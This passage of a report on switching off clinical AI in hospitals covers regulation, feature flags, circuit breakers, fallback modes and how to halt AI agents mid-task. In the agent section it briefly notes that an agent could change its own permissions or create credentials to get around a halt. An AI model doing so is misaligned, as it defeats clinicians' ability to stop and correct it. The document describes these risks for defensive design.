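Perez criticises this arrangement because hospitals must judge the risk themselves but usually can't inspect the model, so they depend on what the provider tells them. Also, when one hospital suspends a system, that doesn't stop the same system elsewhere. The Act doesn't define a safe state or require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped. Public authorities can order a product withdrawn or recalled, but they have no power to use the stop function in Article 14.

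A hospital can also take on the provider's duties unintentionally by putting its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifying it. The original developer then has to cooperate and give reasonable technical access, but Perez points out that these duties mainly concern showing that the product complies with the Act. The hospital could end up responsible for stopping a system that another company still runs.

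After a serious incident, the hospital must tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The provider generally has up to 15 days to report, or 10 if someone has died. For AI that is itself a medical device, the EU's medical device rules govern most reports of harm to patients. Perez would prefer hospitals to notify the provider and the authority at the same time.

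None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. The National Law Review, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act itself lists, such as emergency patient triage, and the later one to AI in products that already need approval under EU safety law, including many medical devices. Until then, European hospitals have to rely on medical device law, national rules and their own policies.

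### US device law and health record rules

No US law specifically requires a hospital to have a kill switch for clinical AI. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would apply to large AI developers rather than hospitals. The FDA mainly regulates the companies that make medical devices, so a hospital doesn't need the agency's permission to stop using a device.

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 largely determines whether a recommendation feature counts as a device. Decision-support software isn't a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information about the patient or from sources such as guidelines, and it must support a health professional's decisions. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation rather than rely primarily on the software.

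In its January 2026 guidance, the FDA interprets these conditions less strictly than it did in 2022. It doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software merely for offering a single recommendation when only one option makes clinical sense. Software for urgent decisions is still likely to count as a device because clinicians have no time to review its reasoning, and this probably includes many sepsis alerts. The guidance isn't binding, but developers who ignore it take a legal risk.

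The same Act excludes software that only transfers, stores or displays laboratory results and other device data, provided it doesn't interpret or analyse them. What remains on screen in data-display-only mode will therefore often fall outside device regulation. A list that still ranks patients by sepsis risk would not qualify, because ranking is a form of analysis.

If a recommendation feature is a medical device, US hospitals must report any death it may have caused or contributed to. The report must go to both the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days. Hospitals must report a serious injury to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if they don't know who made the device. They can report a malfunction that hurt nobody, but they don't have to. The FDA may therefore never learn of a needless switch-off or a fault that staff caught in time.

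Joyce and colleagues describe US oversight of clinical AI as fragmented across the FDA, the federal health department's civil rights office and the office that certifies health record software.

That third office sets the criteria for certified record systems. Under its 2024 rule, a system must let a limited set of identified users select and activate decision support, but the rule doesn't require an emergency stop, a designated lead or a second approver. It also required developers to disclose more about their decision-support tools. By May 2026, according to the Health Sector Coordinating Council, the government had proposed removing some of these requirements. Hospitals should therefore put the controls they need into their contracts.

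### NHS standards

Two safety standards apply to health software in the NHS in England. DCB0129 covers manufacturers, and DCB0160 covers organisations that deploy and use it. NHS England treats both as mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012.

The 2018 versions of the NHS clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 require both the manufacturer and the NHS organisation to appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with suitable training. Both must also keep a hazard log and prepare a safety case, a documented argument that the risks are acceptable. DCB0160 covers introducing the software, changing it and removing it from use.

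A wrong recommendation and a sudden loss of recommendations could both harm patients, so a hospital should record both as hazards and explain how it controls them. The standards don't prescribe a kill switch for AI, but the hospital's plan for switching it off could be one of those controls. The clinical safety officer should help write the plan but can't be the only designated lead, because they are unlikely to be on duty every night.

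### Accreditation guidance

The Joint Commission accredits many US hospitals. In September 2025 it published guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies. The guidance recommends formal governance, continued monitoring and confidential reporting of AI safety events. It is voluntary and not required for accreditation.

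Joyce and colleagues note that the guidance counts unsafe recommendations, declining performance and near misses as safety events. A hospital following it would therefore record the fault behind a switch-off even if no patient had been hurt, which US device law doesn't require. The Health Sector Coordinating Council advises hospitals to expect AI-specific accreditation requirements.

Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, already sets binding conditions for the hospitals it pays, covering nursing, medical staff and quality improvement. The council suggests that hospitals check whether their use of AI affects how they meet these conditions.

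### The duty to provide care without AI

Perez argues that no existing law requires hospitals to be able to deliver care without AI, and proposes such a duty for hospitals, banks and utilities. While the AI was off, a hospital would have to maintain only a minimum level of service, such as enough capacity to triage patients. Regulators would set the minimum for each sector.

The US HIPAA Security Rule requires a plan for operating in an emergency, but the plan's purpose is to keep electronic health data secure. The EU AI Act mentions backup plans only as something a provider may use to make a system robust.

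Perez is probably right that no law states this duty explicitly, but the survey of health law is narrow. Its forty AI instruments do not include rules for activities that existed before AI, and the HIPAA rule is the only health-specific law Perez cites on keeping services running.

Hospitals also have general duties that still apply when software fails. Medicare's conditions require adequate nursing whether or not the sepsis alerts are on, and a court might well find a hospital negligent if its staff could no longer recognise sepsis without them. But these duties set no standard for how well, or for how long, a ward must perform without its AI.

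The Health Sector Coordinating Council is more specific. It recommends a documented manual procedure for every AI tool in an important clinical workflow, and enough trained staff to keep that procedure going for a set period.

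## How the switch works in software

Once the designated lead decides to stop the recommendations, the command has to reach every screen, phone and list where they appear. The lead usually changes a *feature flag*, a stored setting that the software checks before running a function. The change takes effect without anyone installing new software.

### From button to bedside

Suppose the lead in the running example decides at 2:10 a.m. to stop the sepsis alerts. The lead opens the control page, logs in with a password and a code sent to a phone, and selects the feature, the wards and a reason. The software then changes the flag from "on" to "off".

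Workstations and phones still have to pick up the change. If each device checks the flag once a minute, most will have it by 2:11. A laptop that is asleep or a phone without a signal will keep the old setting, so devices should check the flag whenever they wake or reconnect, before they show any advice.

Cloudflare (2025), which carries web traffic for other businesses, describes a settings change that reached its whole network within about a minute. Google took longer to turn off a faulty new feature that disrupted its cloud services in June 2025. Engineers needed about 25 minutes to get the feature's "red button", or off switch, ready and 40 to finish applying it everywhere, according to the copy of Google's report on the status page of Ventrata, a ticketing-software company.

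When the new setting arrives, each device removes the alert, the score and any ranking based on it, and leaves the rest of the chart unchanged. Because a changed flag on the server doesn't prove that this has happened, devices should report which setting they are using. The lead can then see, for example, that 388 of 400 have confirmed, and someone can phone the wards with the other 12. The technical owner can also open the chart of a fictitious patient whose data always set off an alert. The switch has worked if the alert no longer appears in the chart, on the worklist or on the phones.

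The software logs who gave the command, when, for which wards and why. It should also log when each device confirmed the switch, because clinicians may have seen bad advice until then and the hospital will need these times to decide which patients to review.

### Cutting at the model, the interface or the display

A hospital can stop the advice at the model, at the interface between the model and the record system, or on the screen. *CDS Hooks*, a standard from the health-data body HL7, shows what keeps running in each case. Under the standard, the record system sends a request to the AI service at set moments, such as when a clinician opens a chart or signs an order. The service replies with *cards*, short messages that may include suggested orders. It can also send *system actions*, changes the record system may apply without showing them to anyone.

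| Cut | How staff make it | What stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Stop the program that computes scores | New scores | Old scores and cards, queued messages, programs that read the last score |
| Interface | Block the service in the record system | New cards and system actions | The model, old cards, messages the vendor sends straight to phones |
| Display | Hide the advice on every screen | Advice that clinicians can see in the record system | The model, stored scores, system actions, other programs and apps |

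Stopping the model doesn't affect advice it has already sent, and it can leave the record system waiting for replies. A vendor might avoid that wait by having the service send an empty list of cards, but under the standard an empty list means that the service has no advice for this patient. Clinicians couldn't tell whether the patient had no warning signs or the feature was off.

One advantage of the empty list is that it can replace a service's old cards. HL7 recommends that record systems remove old cards when new ones from the same service replace them, but it doesn't specify how long a card stays on screen. If the hospital blocks the service instead, no reply arrives, and an old card may stay there.

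Blocking the service is still a good option for a hospital whose vendor runs the model, because the hospital can do it alone. The standard advises hospitals or their record suppliers to keep a list of allowed services, so staff can block the service by removing it from the list. The service may also hold a temporary key for reading patient data. In the standard's example, the key lasts five minutes. If staff suspect an attack, they should cancel the key as well.

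Hiding the advice on screen is the quickest way to protect clinicians from it, and it lets the model keep running in silent mode while engineers look for the fault. But hiding the advice alone would be dangerous for a tool that uses system actions, because the tool could keep changing orders after its explanations had disappeared. For most tools, the hospital should cut the tool off at both the interface and the display, and also stop the model if it may be under attack.

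Staff also need to know what the software does when one of its parts is missing. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a bedside alert system that uses the language model Claude to write its alerts. If Claude is unavailable, the software instead builds the alert from a template containing the patient's risk score and the two inputs that influenced it most. This is sensible when only the language model has failed. But if a hospital cut off the language model to stop the alerts, the software would keep sending them in slightly plainer wording.

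### What survives a careless cut

| Leftover | Why it survives | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Cached scores | Devices and flowsheets keep copies | Hide every score since the fault began, clear the copies on devices, and keep the originals as evidence |
| Open windows | A chart that was already open shows the old page | Refresh the advice panel alone, so that nobody loses a half-written note |
| Phone notifications | The message has already left the hospital's system | Cancel queued messages, withdraw delivered ones where possible, and ask staff to reassess those patients from the chart |
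| Worklists | The list keeps its last ranking | Sort it by bed number or arrival time |
| Drafted orders | They are waiting for a signature | Find them by their origin, hold them, and ask a clinician to confirm or cancel each one |
| Other programs | They read the score directly | Mark the score as unavailable, and pause any program that can't work without it |

Drafted orders are easy to miss because they no longer look like AI advice. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert for high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. When a clinician clicked "accept", the software put the suggested order in a cart, where the clinician could sign it, cancel it or leave it pending. A pending order can therefore remain after the alert that prompted it has gone. The record system labelled orders that came from the alert, which would let IT staff search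 for them.

A clinician has to check each of these orders against the patient's chart. Deleting them all automatically would be a mistake because, even after the unit change, the sepsis feature in the running example correctly flags two patients a day, and their antibiotics should go ahead.

Switching off the AI can also cause errors in other programs that use its output. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's implementation guide gives the example of an AI that triages patients and passes its results to software for managing beds and staff. If the staffing program treats a missing score as zero, it will classify every patient as low risk and may move nurses away from a ward that needs them. Hospitals should therefore list every program that reads the score and test how each one handles a missing value.

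The risk grows as hospitals reorganise care around AI. Participants in the study *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* worried that losing one AI system could quickly disrupt a whole course of care, for instance where doctors had come to rely on getting scan results while the patient was still in the room. The study recommends "failure isolators", features that reveal a failure and keep it from spreading. One example would be a staffing program that ignores missing scores and alerts a manager.

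### Switching off only part of the feature

A fault may affect only some patients. Suppose the hospital in the running example uses two laboratories, each serving half of its patients, and only one has changed its units. In true-case equivalents a day, the three choices compare as follows:

- Leaving the feature on everywhere gives 1.43.
- Switching it off everywhere gives 1.48.
- Switching it off only for patients of the affected laboratory gives 1.90.

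The partial switch-off is clearly better if staff have correctly identified the affected patients. In this case, the software should withhold the alert for any patient with recent laboratory results in the new units, rather than for a particular ward, because patients who change wards keep their earlier results. If the lead can't tell how far the fault extends, it is safer to switch the feature off across the whole hospital, then turn it back on for groups that staff have checked.

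Switching off by patient group is useful when a model fails for one kind of patient, such as people over 80. In that case, the record system needs the patient's age and should withhold the recommendation if the age is missing. Switching off by version is only useful while two versions are in use at the same time, for example when some wards are trying out an update.

Cloud platforms offer broader controls. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of how companies can govern AI while it is running, lists four: limiting how often customers can use a model, suspending a customer, retiring a version, and shutting down the whole platform. These controls can't be applied to a single ward, so the hospital has to build that ability into its own systems.

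The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide on outside suppliers recommends escalating in steps, from limiting the rate of use to restricting inputs or outputs, then reducing the AI's capabilities and finally shutting it down. It also recommends a plan for continuing care at each step. These steps suit a chatbot that someone is abusing better than a sepsis alert. On a day with 30 alerts, a limit of 20 would block the last 10, however ill those patients were.

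### Circuit breakers

Some faults are clear enough that software can respond without waiting for the lead. A *circuit breaker* stops sending requests to a component that keeps failing. The book *Release It!*, by the software engineer Michael Nygard, popularised the idea. As in an electrical circuit, "closed" means the connection is working.

- **Closed:** the record system sends requests to the model as usual.
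- **Open:** after a set number of failures, the record system stops sending requests.
- **Half-open:** after a pause, the record system sends a few test requests. If they succeed, the breaker closes. If they fail, it opens again.

HL7 expects services to reply in about half a second. A hospital might set the breaker to open after five requests in a row go unanswered for two seconds each, and to try again after ten minutes. This keeps clinicians from waiting for a model that isn't responding. It also follows the advice in Amazon Web Services' *Implement graceful degradation* to turn "hard" dependencies into "soft" ones. A chart has a hard dependency on the model if it can't load without the model's reply.

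An ordinary circuit breaker would not have opened when the laboratory changed units, because the model still responded promptly. If the hospital also counted implausible inputs as failures, the breaker could open after a few creatinine results in the new units.

The half-open state needs more care in a hospital than on a website. If the breaker opened because the model was giving bad advice, test requests could show clinicians more bad advice, so the tests should run in silent mode and people should approve the return to normal. After a simple loss of connection, the breaker can close by itself.

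*Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) describes a similar automatic response in Oralytics, a digital-health study. When the AI couldn't retrieve the data it needed, the software used a preset decision that wasn't tailored to the person. The data stayed complete, so researchers could later reconstruct what had happened. A hospital should log automatic switch-offs as carefully as those the lead makes.

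### Watchdog timers

A *watchdog timer* detects a component that has stopped. The component has to reset the timer regularly, and if the timer runs out, the software takes a preset action. For a sepsis feature that scores patients every hour, the timer might run for 90 minutes. If no scoring run finishes in that time, every screen shows a notice that the alerts aren't working.

The scoring component should reset the watchdog timer only after it finishes useful work. If a background program sends the reset signal instead, the resets may continue long after scoring has stopped and hide the failure. Even a good watchdog can't detect wrong scores, so the statistical monitoring is still needed.

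Clinicians also benefit from a sign that the AI is running. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes AI Consult, a tool at the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health that interrupts clinicians only when it detects a serious risk. When it finds nothing to report, it shows an unobtrusive green signal, so clinicians can tell a reassuring result from a tool that has stopped.

### When the switch service is unreachable

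A device that can't reach the switch service won't receive the lead's command. If its last known setting was "off", it should keep recommendations off, even after a restart. Otherwise a brief network fault could bring back advice that the lead had stopped.

If the last setting was "on", the device can either keep showing the advice or hide it until the connection returns. Suppose the switch service fails four times a year for two hours each time. If devices hid the sepsis alerts immediately, the hospital would lose a working feature for eight hours a year, and with it about 0.28 true-case equivalents. Hiding the alerts would help only if the feature also became faulty and the lead tried to stop it during those eight hours. With one fault a year at a random time, the chance of that is about 1 in 1,100.

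The sepsis alerts can reasonably continue for, say, four hours without contact, which is longer than the usual outage, before the software hides them. For a tool that could recommend a fatal overdose, the limit should be a few minutes. The council's guide requires the control to default to behaviour that keeps patients safe, but leaves hospitals to work out what that is for each tool.

The calculation assumes that the two failures are unrelated, but a cyberattack could disable the switch service and corrupt the model at the same time. The lead therefore needs another way to stop the advice, such as phoning an engineer who can block the AI service directly or disconnect its server.

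### Halting an AI agent partway through a task

An *AI agent* carries out a series of actions, so stopping it at the wrong moment can cause harm. Suppose an agent is replacing one antibiotic with another. It cancels the old order, places the new one and messages the pharmacy. If someone stops it between the first two steps, the patient has no antibiotic.

One solution is to group related steps into a *transaction*, which the record system completes either in full or not at all. CDS Hooks recommends this for suggestions that contain several actions. A halt can then come before or after the change of antibiotic, but not in the middle. The message to the pharmacy should come last, because nobody can unsend it.

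Besides the ability to interrupt an agent and hold its remaining actions, the Health Sector Coordinating Council requires hospitals to preserve the agent's state for investigators. A practical procedure would be:

1. Block new tasks, including those from other AI agents.
2. Let any transaction already under way finish, or cancel all of it.
3. Move the remaining actions into a queue where nothing runs without a person's approval.
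4. Withdraw the agent's credentials, so that it can no longer change records.
5. Save its instructions, its logs and its place in each task.
6. Have a clinician review the unfinished tasks, starting with any in which the agent stopped a treatment without replacing it.

Even if the agent turns out to be sound, the reviewer should check each held action against the patient's current data before releasing it. An insulin dose that was right at 8 a.m. may be dangerous at noon if the patient has missed a meal.

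An agent is easier to halt if it already needs permission for important steps. The council wants a person to give approval before an agent places an order, changes a medical record or contacts a patient. Staff can then stop the agent by withholding approval. Agents also mustn't be able to change their own permissions or create new credentials, since they could use either to get around the halt.

Work that the agent has handed to another agent is harder to stop. A scheduling agent may already have assigned a second agent to send letters to patients, which will continue unless staff stop it too. The hospital therefore needs a record of which agents can give tasks to which others. The council wants hospitals to test these procedures at least once a year.

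### Keeping the switch independent

The kill switch should share as little as possible with the AI it controls. If the off button is on the vendor's website and runs on the same servers as the model, one crash can disable both. Similarly, if an AI agent has to process the stop command itself, a fault in the agent can keep the switch from working. The switch should instead cut off the agent's access to the record system, which works whether or not the agent responds.

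A login failure could also keep staff from reaching the switch. Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own products, so a failure across its network could lock its engineers out of the tools they need to repair it. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* describes how the company built backup ways to authorise access to 18 key services, which more than 200 staff practised using on April 7, 2026. In a hospital, the designated lead might need the central login system, the network and a phone code to reach the switch. A sealed emergency password and a direct line to an engineer would let the lead get the AI's recommendations switched off if any of these failed.

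Amazon follows the same principle in its data centres. AWS runs its main services separately in groups of data centres that share little or nothing, and avoids updating more than one group at a time. A hospital could easily apply the rule about updates by never updating the AI and its kill switch on the same night.

### The argument against fallback code

Some engineers think emergency modes are themselves a hazard. Jacob Gabrielson, a senior engineer at Amazon, argues this in AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*. In a 2019 post on the blog A Nickel's Worth, he traces the argument to a 2006 internal Amazon document titled "Modes Considered Harmful".

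Gabrielson's main example is an outage from around 2001. Amazon's website had begun to show how quickly each product could ship. The web servers got this information from a *cache*, a store of recent answers that reduced requests to the main database. As a fallback, the servers queried the database directly if the cache failed. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at around the same time. Every server then queried the database at once, and it locked up. The whole website went down, and so did Amazon's warehouses worldwide, which used the same database. Without the fallback, customers would have lost only the shipping speeds.

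The fallback had problems that Gabrielson considers typical. Engineers could hardly test it, because the fault appeared only when many machines failed together. Nobody noticed the fault for months because the code rarely ran. When it finally ran, the system was already in trouble, and the fallback made things worse. Amazon therefore prefers to make the main system more reliable. Where it can't avoid a fallback, it tries to run both versions all the time, for instance by choosing between their answers at random.

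Engineers at DoorDash, a food-delivery company, view fallbacks more favourably. They accept that a fallback is usually slower or worse than the main system, but defend it as a last resort. Gabrielson accepts that people need backup plans outside software. If an airport's display boards fail, for example, staff have to write the flights on whiteboards, however awkward that is.

Data-display-only mode avoids much of the problem because clinicians already use the data display all day, and the recommendations are an addition to it. On a normal day in the running example, 180 of the 200 patients have no alert, so staff constantly work with charts without alerts. Gabrielson's objection would apply in full to a hospital that kept a separate emergency viewer for patient data and opened it only when the AI failed.

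However, the code that removes the recommendations runs rarely, and it can fail in the way Gabrielson describes. On December 5, 2025, Cloudflare's engineers followed the standard procedure to turn off an internal testing tool with a kill switch. The switch had worked several times before, but nobody had ever used it on this type of rule. The software skipped the rule correctly, but an error that had been in the code for years made it crash when a later step looked for the rule's result. For about 25 minutes, the failure affected customers who account for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

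A hospital could make the same mistake if its chart page can't load without a risk score. By switching off a faulty sepsis alert, the lead would then cause downtime and leave clinicians with no data display. A successful test on one feature is weak evidence that the next can be switched off safely, because each may be built into the chart differently.

Cloudflare now releases most settings changes gradually and reverses them automatically if something breaks. A hospital can do the same with a kill switch. Suppose the lead switches off the sepsis alerts on one ward, checks for five minutes that its charts still load, and then switches off the rest. The delay does only about 0.003 true-case equivalents of harm, which is very little to accept to avoid losing charts across the hospital. If a tool is recommending overdoses, the lead should switch it off everywhere at once.

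### How often to test the switch

A broken kill switch can go unnoticed until someone needs it. Safety engineers estimate this risk with a simple formula:

average probability of failure on demand ≈ failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

The formula divides by 2 because a hidden failure can begin at any time between two tests. On average it begins halfway through, so the switch stays broken for half the interval before the next test finds it. If the switch develops a hidden failure once every five years (0.2 a year) and staff test it annually, it will be broken about 0.2 × 1 ÷ 2 = 10% of the time. With monthly tests, the figure is 0.2 × (1/12) ÷ 2, or about 0.8%.

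Testing also has a downside if it interrupts a working feature. The table is based on three assumptions: each test turns off the sepsis alerts throughout the hospital for ten minutes, one real fault occurs each year, and a broken switch lets bad advice continue for an extra day. The losses are in true-case equivalents per year.

| Time between tests | Chance that the switch fails when needed | Loss from a broken switch | Loss from testing | Total |
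|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 10% | 0.096 | 0.006 | 0.10 |
| Three months | 2.5% | 0.024 | 0.023 | 0.05 |
| A month | 0.8% | 0.008 | 0.069 | 0.08 |
| A week | 0.2% | 0.002 | 0.300 | 0.30 |

Under these assumptions, testing every three months is best. Testing one ward at a time, or with only fictitious patients, lowers the cost enough to make monthly tests worthwhile. A dosing tool also justifies more frequent tests because a day's delay could be fatal.

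A second way to stop the advice helps a great deal if it fails independently of the first. If two such switches each have 0.2 hidden failures a year and are tested on the same day once a year, the chance that both are broken when needed is about 1.3%. If one failure in ten disables both, perhaps because they use the same login system, the chance rises to about 2%. That is still far below the 10% for a single switch, but nearly half of the remaining risk comes from failures that disable both.

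The formula optimistically assumes that a test finds every failure. Suppose a monthly test covers the workstations but not the phones or the backup password, and so misses 30% of possible failures. If staff check those parts only once every five years, the switch will fail about 15% of the times it is needed, more often than if they ran a complete test once a year. In a complete test, staff confirm that the command reaches the wards, open real charts to check that they still load, log in with the backup password and then turn the feature back on.

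## Choosing a safe degraded mode

A kill switch can put the software into data-display-only mode, but a hospital could instead keep the AI on for some patients, return to an older version or use a simple rule. Each of these is a *degraded mode*, in which the system runs without some of its functions. Hospitals should compare them in advance, because the designated lead will have little time to do so during a fault.

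### Comparing states by their hazards

Safety engineers start by listing *hazards*, the ways a system could harm someone. They check whether each candidate state removes, worsens or has no effect on each hazard, and whether it creates new ones. They reject any state that leaves an unacceptable hazard, then compare the rest by how likely and how serious the remaining harm is.

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), which covers devices that adjust a treatment automatically, helps with the list of hazards. It groups them by whether they come from the patient, the device or its users. Hazards from users are easy to forget and include trusting the automation too much, losing track of a patient's condition and losing skills through lack of practice.

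For the unit change in the running example, part of the comparison might look like this:

| Hazard | Faulty alerts left on | Data-display-only mode | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians miss sepsis | 2 cases a day | 2.2 cases a day | Probably more, because results arrive later |
| Patients get work-ups they don't need | 28 a day | 6 a day | Unknown |
| Staff assume that software is watching for sepsis | Yes | Yes, until someone tells them | Unlikely |
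| Staff misread a laboratory result | Unlikely, because the chart prints the unit | Unlikely, for the same reason | More likely, through copying errors |
| Staff can't see allergies or current medications | No | No | Yes, unless they have a printed copy |

Data-display-only mode is a better fallback than paper here. Paper adds hazards and removes hardly any, because the chart is still right.

If the laboratory sent wrong values, the chart would be unreliable too, and paper might be safer. A hospital therefore has to compare the fallback options for each kind of fault, and may need more than one safe state for the same tool.

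### Systems that can stop and systems that must keep working

The choice of a safe degraded mode depends partly on what would happen to the patient if the system stopped and nobody reacted for a few minutes. *Auricular vagus nerve stimulator for closed-loop biofeedback-based operation* describes a device that stimulates a nerve in the ear. If the voltage or current exceeds its limits, a circuit cuts the stimulation power immediately, without waiting for the device's processor. The patient misses some treatment but is unlikely to come to harm. Engineers call a system *fail-safe* if a fault puts it into a safe condition like this.

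Turning off a ventilator isn't safe for a patient who can't breathe unaided, so the ventilator has to be *fail-operational*, meaning that it keeps working despite a fault. *A Simple Ventilator Designed To Be Used in Shortage Crises* cites a standard for emergency ventilators that requires a backup for power failures, such as an external battery supply.

For some devices, the safest action depends on the patient's condition. *Dependability enhancing mechanisms for integrated clinical environments* describes a computer that stops a pain-medicine pump if a patient's oxygen readings suggest an overdose. Stopping the pump may leave the patient in pain, but giving more of the medicine could stop their breathing.

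Switching off an AI's advice is safer than switching off a ventilator because advice reaches the patient only through a clinician. Nurses and doctors look for sepsis whether or not an alert appears, so the sepsis feature can stop. But if staff no longer do a task that the AI does, switching off the AI leaves that task undone.

### The steps from full function to paper

A hospital can give up functions in several steps. The table lists them roughly in order of how much functionality staff lose, though staff may lose very little in a rollback.

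| Step | What staff still have | Faults it survives | Faults it doesn't survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict to validated patients | Advice for groups in which the model still works | A failure in one known group | A fault that affects everyone |
| Abstain when uncertain | Advice on patients whose data pass the checks | Unusual patients, impossible values | Confident errors, wrong values that look normal |
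| Roll back | Advice from an older version | A bad update | Corrupted data, most drift |
| Use a simpler rule | Cruder advice | Any fault confined to the model | Errors in the data that the rule uses |
| Data-display-only mode | The chart | Any fault confined to the model, and data errors that clinicians can recognise | Data errors that look normal |
| Paper | Examination, phone calls and handwritten notes | Any fault in the record system | Errors made in the laboratory, or false statements already copied into notes |

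*Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends that when an AI has a persistent fault, the hospital restrict it to defined uses, roll it back or withdraw it. In the paper's hypothetical example, a sepsis model in intensive care becomes less reliable for particular groups of patients, so restricting its use would be suitable.

A sudden rollback can also disrupt care if clinicians have adapted to the newer version, according to the article. This is a plausible argument rather than a finding. For example, if the new version sent fewer alerts, nurses may have started to treat each one as more urgent. Staff therefore need to be told about a rollback, even if the screen looks the same.

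Rolling back to an earlier version rarely helps with drift, because that version was usually trained on even older data. The exception is a model that has recently retrained itself on bad data.

Abstaining means the software gives no answer for a patient when its checks suggest the answer would be unreliable. COMPOSER, the San Diego sepsis model, abstains by marking a case "indeterminate". As in an outage, the software should show clinicians that it has given no answer.

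KinyaMed is a Rwandan project to sort patients' written messages into critical, urgent and routine (Bayizere, 2026). If the software can't classify a message, it places the message below the critical cases but above the urgent and routine ones. This is sensible, since the software has no estimate of how ill that patient is.

A model's confidence alone is not enough to decide when it should abstain. Bayizere found that a KinyaMed model would load without its tokenizer, the component that converts words into numbers the model can process. The model couldn't read the messages but still produced normal-looking probabilities. Bayizere first thought the model had learned to give every message the same answer, and realised the mistake only when the results contradicted an earlier record. The project's testing tool now checks how many words the tokenizer fails to recognise.

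Bayizere also proposes, but hasn't built, a consistency check. The software would classify each message twice, the second time without capitals or punctuation, and give no answer if the results differed. In a test on 200 messages, capitalisation changed the predicted urgency of 31.5%, though the messages came from only nine distinct sentences. The check would catch an unstable model, but not one that gives the same wrong answer both times.

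### The unit change, step by step

The table shows how much the choice can matter in the running example. It gives each option's value in true-case equivalents a day, using the same assumptions as before.

| Option | Value a day | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the faulty feature on | 0.53 | It misses half of the cases and raises 28 false alarms |
| Restrict to validated patients | 1.48 | The only laboratory serves everyone, so no group is left |
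| Abstain when uncertain | 1.39 | The checks stop most of the bad advice |
| Roll back | 0.53 | The old version receives the same data |
| Use a rule based on vital signs | 1.05 | The rule ignores laboratory results but is crude |
| Data-display-only mode | 1.48 | Clinicians can read the results correctly |

The figure for abstaining assumes that the software gives no answer for 90% of patients and is as faulty as before for the rest. A check for impossible values would reject a creatinine of 88 but accept a lactate of 4, so it would miss patients with only a lactate measurement.

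The vital-signs rule is assumed to send 24 alerts a day and catch 2.2 of the 4 sepsis cases (55%). The fault does not affect it, but clinicians do better without it. At that alert rate, the rule would have to catch about 65% of cases to match clinicians working without it. A hospital should therefore measure how well its simple rule performs before relying on it in an emergency.

Going straight to data-display-only mode and testing the older version in silent mode is usually better than trying each step in turn. If the lead rolled the model back and waited a day to see whether the alerts improved, the hospital would lose 0.96 true-case equivalents compared with switching the feature off. In silent mode, engineers would probably see within hours that the older version was also producing too many alerts.

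Rolling back immediately to the old version restores the full 2.32 a day if a bad update is the cause, but leaves the hospital with 0.53 if it isn't. Rolling back is better than switching off when the lead is more than about 54% sure that the update is to blame. A vendor's update the night before, with no change at the laboratory, might well be enough to justify that confidence.

### KinyaMed's keyword fallback

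A simple fallback rule can be worse than no rule. An earlier version of KinyaMed searched messages for keywords whenever no AI model was available. On Kinyarwanda test messages, it recognised only a small minority of critical cases and sent most of the rest to the routine queue with a confidently worded message. Bayizere doesn't give exact rates because the script that produced them was never saved.

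Bayizere removed the fallback, arguing that "nobody triages a patient the system has already triaged". If the model is missing, fails or takes too long, the software now displays an instruction to triage by hand. It doesn't record an urgency or put the patient in a queue, so nothing suggests that the patient has already been triaged.

KinyaMed has never been used with patients, and no clinician has checked its labels, so we can't use it to estimate how often such a fallback would cause harm. The reasoning still applies to hospitals. A sepsis rule that caught 10% of cases would do little damage if clinicians kept looking for the rest, but it would be disastrous if they assumed that unflagged patients didn't have sepsis.

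KinyaMed still supports simple rules, but they can only make a case more urgent. The database rejects any record in which a rule has lowered the urgency. A rule therefore can't move a critical patient to the routine queue, although a bad one could fill the critical queue with patients who don't belong there. The list of rules is currently empty because no clinician has approved any.

### Preset decisions in the Oralytics trial

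The Oralytics trial used much simpler fallbacks successfully, partly because its mistakes did little harm. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial's AI, which decided twice a day whether to send people a phone message encouraging them to brush their teeth. The trial enrolled 79 people and ran from September 2023 to July 2024. The team prepared three responses to faults, and the software used all of them.

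| Fault | Preset response | Days used | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI service went down | The phone followed the last schedule it had received | 4 | 23 or 24 each day |
| The software couldn't build a new schedule | It chose at random whether to send each message, with equal probability | 3 | 1, 1 and 5 |
| Data for learning were missing or malformed | The AI didn't learn from that data point | 8 | 1 each day |

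Falling back on the old schedule helped the most people. Every morning, the software planned each person's messages for 70 days, so a phone could keep delivering them without the AI. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) explains that, for days without data, the software reused the person's latest brushing score and assumed they hadn't opened the app, since that was the most likely reason for not receiving a newer schedule.

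Falling back to an old schedule or a random choice would not work for sepsis. Yesterday's score is a poor predictor of who will develop sepsis in the next four hours. Random alerts for half of the running example's patients would flag 2 people with sepsis and 98 without it, for a value of −3.2 true-case equivalents a day. False sepsis alerts do more harm than unnecessary reminders to brush your teeth, which do almost none.

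Oralytics also needed a decision every time because it was a clinical trial. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* argues that without preset fallbacks, staff might improvise during a fault and leave no record of what they did. A hospital has the same reason to choose its degraded mode in advance, but it doesn't need the software to keep making decisions.

The rule about learning is more useful to hospitals. If a model retrains itself, engineers should exclude data from the period of the fault. Otherwise the model could learn from a mix of old and new units and stay faulty after the laboratory feed is repaired.

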